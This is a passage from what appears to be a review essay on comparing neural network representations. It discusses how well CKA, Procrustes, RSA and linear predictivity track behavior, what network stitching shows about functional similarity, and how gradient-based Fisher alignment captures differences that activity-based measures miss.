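Four statistics describing how well a subset covered the vowel plane were little help in identifying the harmful choices in advance, explaining only about a tenth of the variation in the gap. A researcher could instead score a few already trained networks on several candidate input sets before training a new one. If the networks rank differently from set to set, training on one set will probably favor something different from training on another. After training, scoring the new network on categories left out of the loss would show whether the match extends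 to them.

### A low score with the same output

A score can also fall when nothing important has changed. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues studied this in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) using stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small fitted map. If the combined network still does its task, the upper layers can use what the lower layers provide. Convolutional networks with the same design but different starting weights often kept nearly all their accuracy when joined by a single linear map.

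They then stitched a trained network to itself. The map initially changed nothing, so the stitched network started out identical to the original. They trained only the map, with one loss term to preserve accuracy and another to lower the CKA between the responses before and after it. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. Stitching pairs of separately trained networks of a similar type gave an average CKA of 0.92, so by this measure the network had become less similar to itself than two such networks usually are to each other.

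Two networks could get a low similarity score yet produce nearly the same output if they differ mainly along directions that later layers barely use. Suppose a layer's responses vary equally along ten directions and the later layers ignore one of them. Multiplying the responses along that direction by 2.5 lowers their CKA with the original responses from 1 to just under 0.70 and has no effect on the output. Linear predictivity would remain at 1, because a regression can undo the stretch. Defenders of permissive measures have this kind of harmless difference in mind, and a network trained on CKA would be penalized for it.

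Csiszárik and colleagues found a related result when they stitched two different networks together. They began with the linear map that best reproduced the second network's responses, then trained it to improve the combined network's performance. As performance improved, both CKA and R² fell. R² had to fall, since the starting map already had the highest possible value. But the result shows that the closest copy of a layer's responses isn't necessarily the most useful one for the layers above.

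The researchers also tried maps that could pass along only 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Training these maps on the task gave higher accuracy than choosing the dimensions that reproduced the most variance. Variance is therefore an unreliable guide to what the later layers need, which is a particular problem for CKA because it heavily weights the directions with the most variance.

Almudévar and Ortega generalize these observations using usable information, the information a given family of predictors can extract from a representation. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if each contains all the usable information about the answer that the other does. To measure this, Almudévar and Ortega stitch the networks in both directions and keep the lower of the two results. Both directions matter because an early layer can replace a later one that has discarded information, but the later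 layer can't recover that information.

A perfect match guarantees functional similarity. If a permitted map turns X exactly into Y, anything that reads from Y can read from the mapped X instead, whatever the task. The reverse doesn't hold, because two networks can solve a task equally well while keeping different details that the task doesn't need. In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, pairs of layers with R² close to 1 almost always kept more than 95% of their accuracy when stitched, but so did many pairs with a low R².

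The guarantee applies to exact matches, and the experiments used ordinary trained networks of similar types. A network trained to raise the score could be an exception, because Cloos and colleagues optimized random numbers until they scored high, and the results still lacked some of the task information in the target.

Stitching results also depend on the task. Almudévar and Ortega grouped 100 classes of photographs into 20 broader ones and tested the same networks on both sets. Stitched networks almost always kept a larger share of their accuracy on the broad classes. Two networks that are interchangeable for telling flowers from fish may therefore differ when the task is to tell roses from tulips. When the target is another network, stitching on a fine-grained task is a stronger check than stitching on one with broad classes.

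### Which measures track behavior

If neither a high score nor a low one settles whether two networks work alike, researchers can at least ask which scores go along with similar behavior. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* tested this on 19 vision models and 20 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes, distorted photographs and faces. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to each model's responses and compared which images the models got right and which mistakes they made. They then correlated each measure's scores for pairs of models with the similarity of the models' behavior:

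| Measure | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

An even stricter measure, soft matching, did not obviously help. It was the best measure at separating convolutional networks from transformers, with an average d′ of 1.61. But the two groups hardly differed in behavior, and even the most sensitive behavioral measure had a d′ of only 0.61. Soft matching therefore emphasized a difference that mattered little for someone who cares about behavior.

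Yamins and Nayebi object that many of the 19 models had random filters and performed poorly. Their theorems apply only to networks that solve hard tasks, which excludes these models. Among networks that perform well, they predict the opposite result, that linear predictivity tracks behavior better than RSA or CKA does. They expect this because RSA and CKA also respond to duplicated or rescaled units that have no effect on the task. They have not tested this prediction.

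A rough calculation suggests that the objection is serious. The models included random versions of four architectures. If that means four of the 19 models were untrained, 60 pairs combine a trained model with an untrained one and 105 contain two trained models. Even the least sensitive behavioral measure separated these two groups with a d′ of 1.68. Assuming equal spread within the groups, a score that recorded only whether a pair was mixed would correlate at about 0.63 with that measure. Most of the correlation between Procrustes and behavior could therefore come from separating mixed pairs from trained ones. Linear predictivity separated them much less well, with a d′ of 0.55 compared with 3.73 for Procrustes.

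That distinction matters for training, though. A network that starts from random weights is the kind of model that Yamins and Nayebi want to exclude, and a target that barely separates it from a trained network provides little signal for changing its weights. Their objection is more relevant to fine-tuning, where the network already performs well.

The study's use of linear readouts to measure behavior may also favor some measures, because CKA and Procrustes are closely related to how well linear readouts of two systems agree. According to the study, a sparser readout, which depends on a few units, could give different results and make the tuning of single units more important.

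Researchers could settle the dispute by repeating the comparison using only networks that perform well and have similar accuracy but make different mistakes. If linear predictivity tracked those mistakes better than CKA and RSA, that would support Yamins and Nayebi's explanation. If CKA and Procrustes stayed ahead, random filters could not be the reason. Adding back the untrained networks would show how much of the original result they produced. The theorems also imply that linear predictivity should improve as tasks get harder or networks get narrower, because more units would then be necessary.

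Such a test would need enough images to score the fitted measures fairly. Avitan and Golan point out that linear predictivity and CCA had not been cross-validated when they failed to match corresponding layers of separately trained networks, which CKA did match, so the failure may have come from overfitting. The behavioral study did score linear predictivity on held-out images. CCA's low correlation is harder to interpret, because many of the image sets had fewer images than the layers had units, and CCA can then fit almost any pair of layers perfectly.

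### What the responses leave out

Two systems with identical responses can still differ in what they do next. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proved this for learning in a network's output layer. The gradient from one example depends on the activity a entering that layer and the error e in the outputs. If g and g′ are the gradients from two examples, their overlap is

g · g′ = (a · a′)(e · e′)

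Similarity measures compare only the networks' activity. Suppose two tasks share the same frozen network and the same long list of possible answers, but one task allows only dog breeds and the other only makes of car. The two representations are identical on any set of photographs, so every measure gives a perfect score. But the errors involve different answers, so the dot product of the two error vectors, e · e′, is zero. Training on one task therefore changes the output layer in a direction perpendicular to the changes from training on the other.

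Sweeney measures this with Fisher alignment, which compares two tasks by averaging the squared overlap over many pairs of examples and normalizing the result to a cosine. One test with the language model Llama-3.1-8B used tasks that had the same text before the answer and differed only in the word the model had to produce. The test was to predict which task would be most useful to train on before moving to another. Methods based on activity alone picked the best task 20% of the time, no better than chance, while an estimate of Fisher alignment did so 66.7% of the time. When the tasks used naturally different kinds of text, methods based on activity alone were competitive.

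The proof covers only the output layer, and the example with dogs and cars is deliberately extreme. But the same problem arises when a student network is trained to match a teacher. Even if the student copies one of the teacher's layers exactly, the two can diverge once they continue learning from different labels. A researcher can compare gradients as well as responses when the target is another network, but brain recordings provide only responses.
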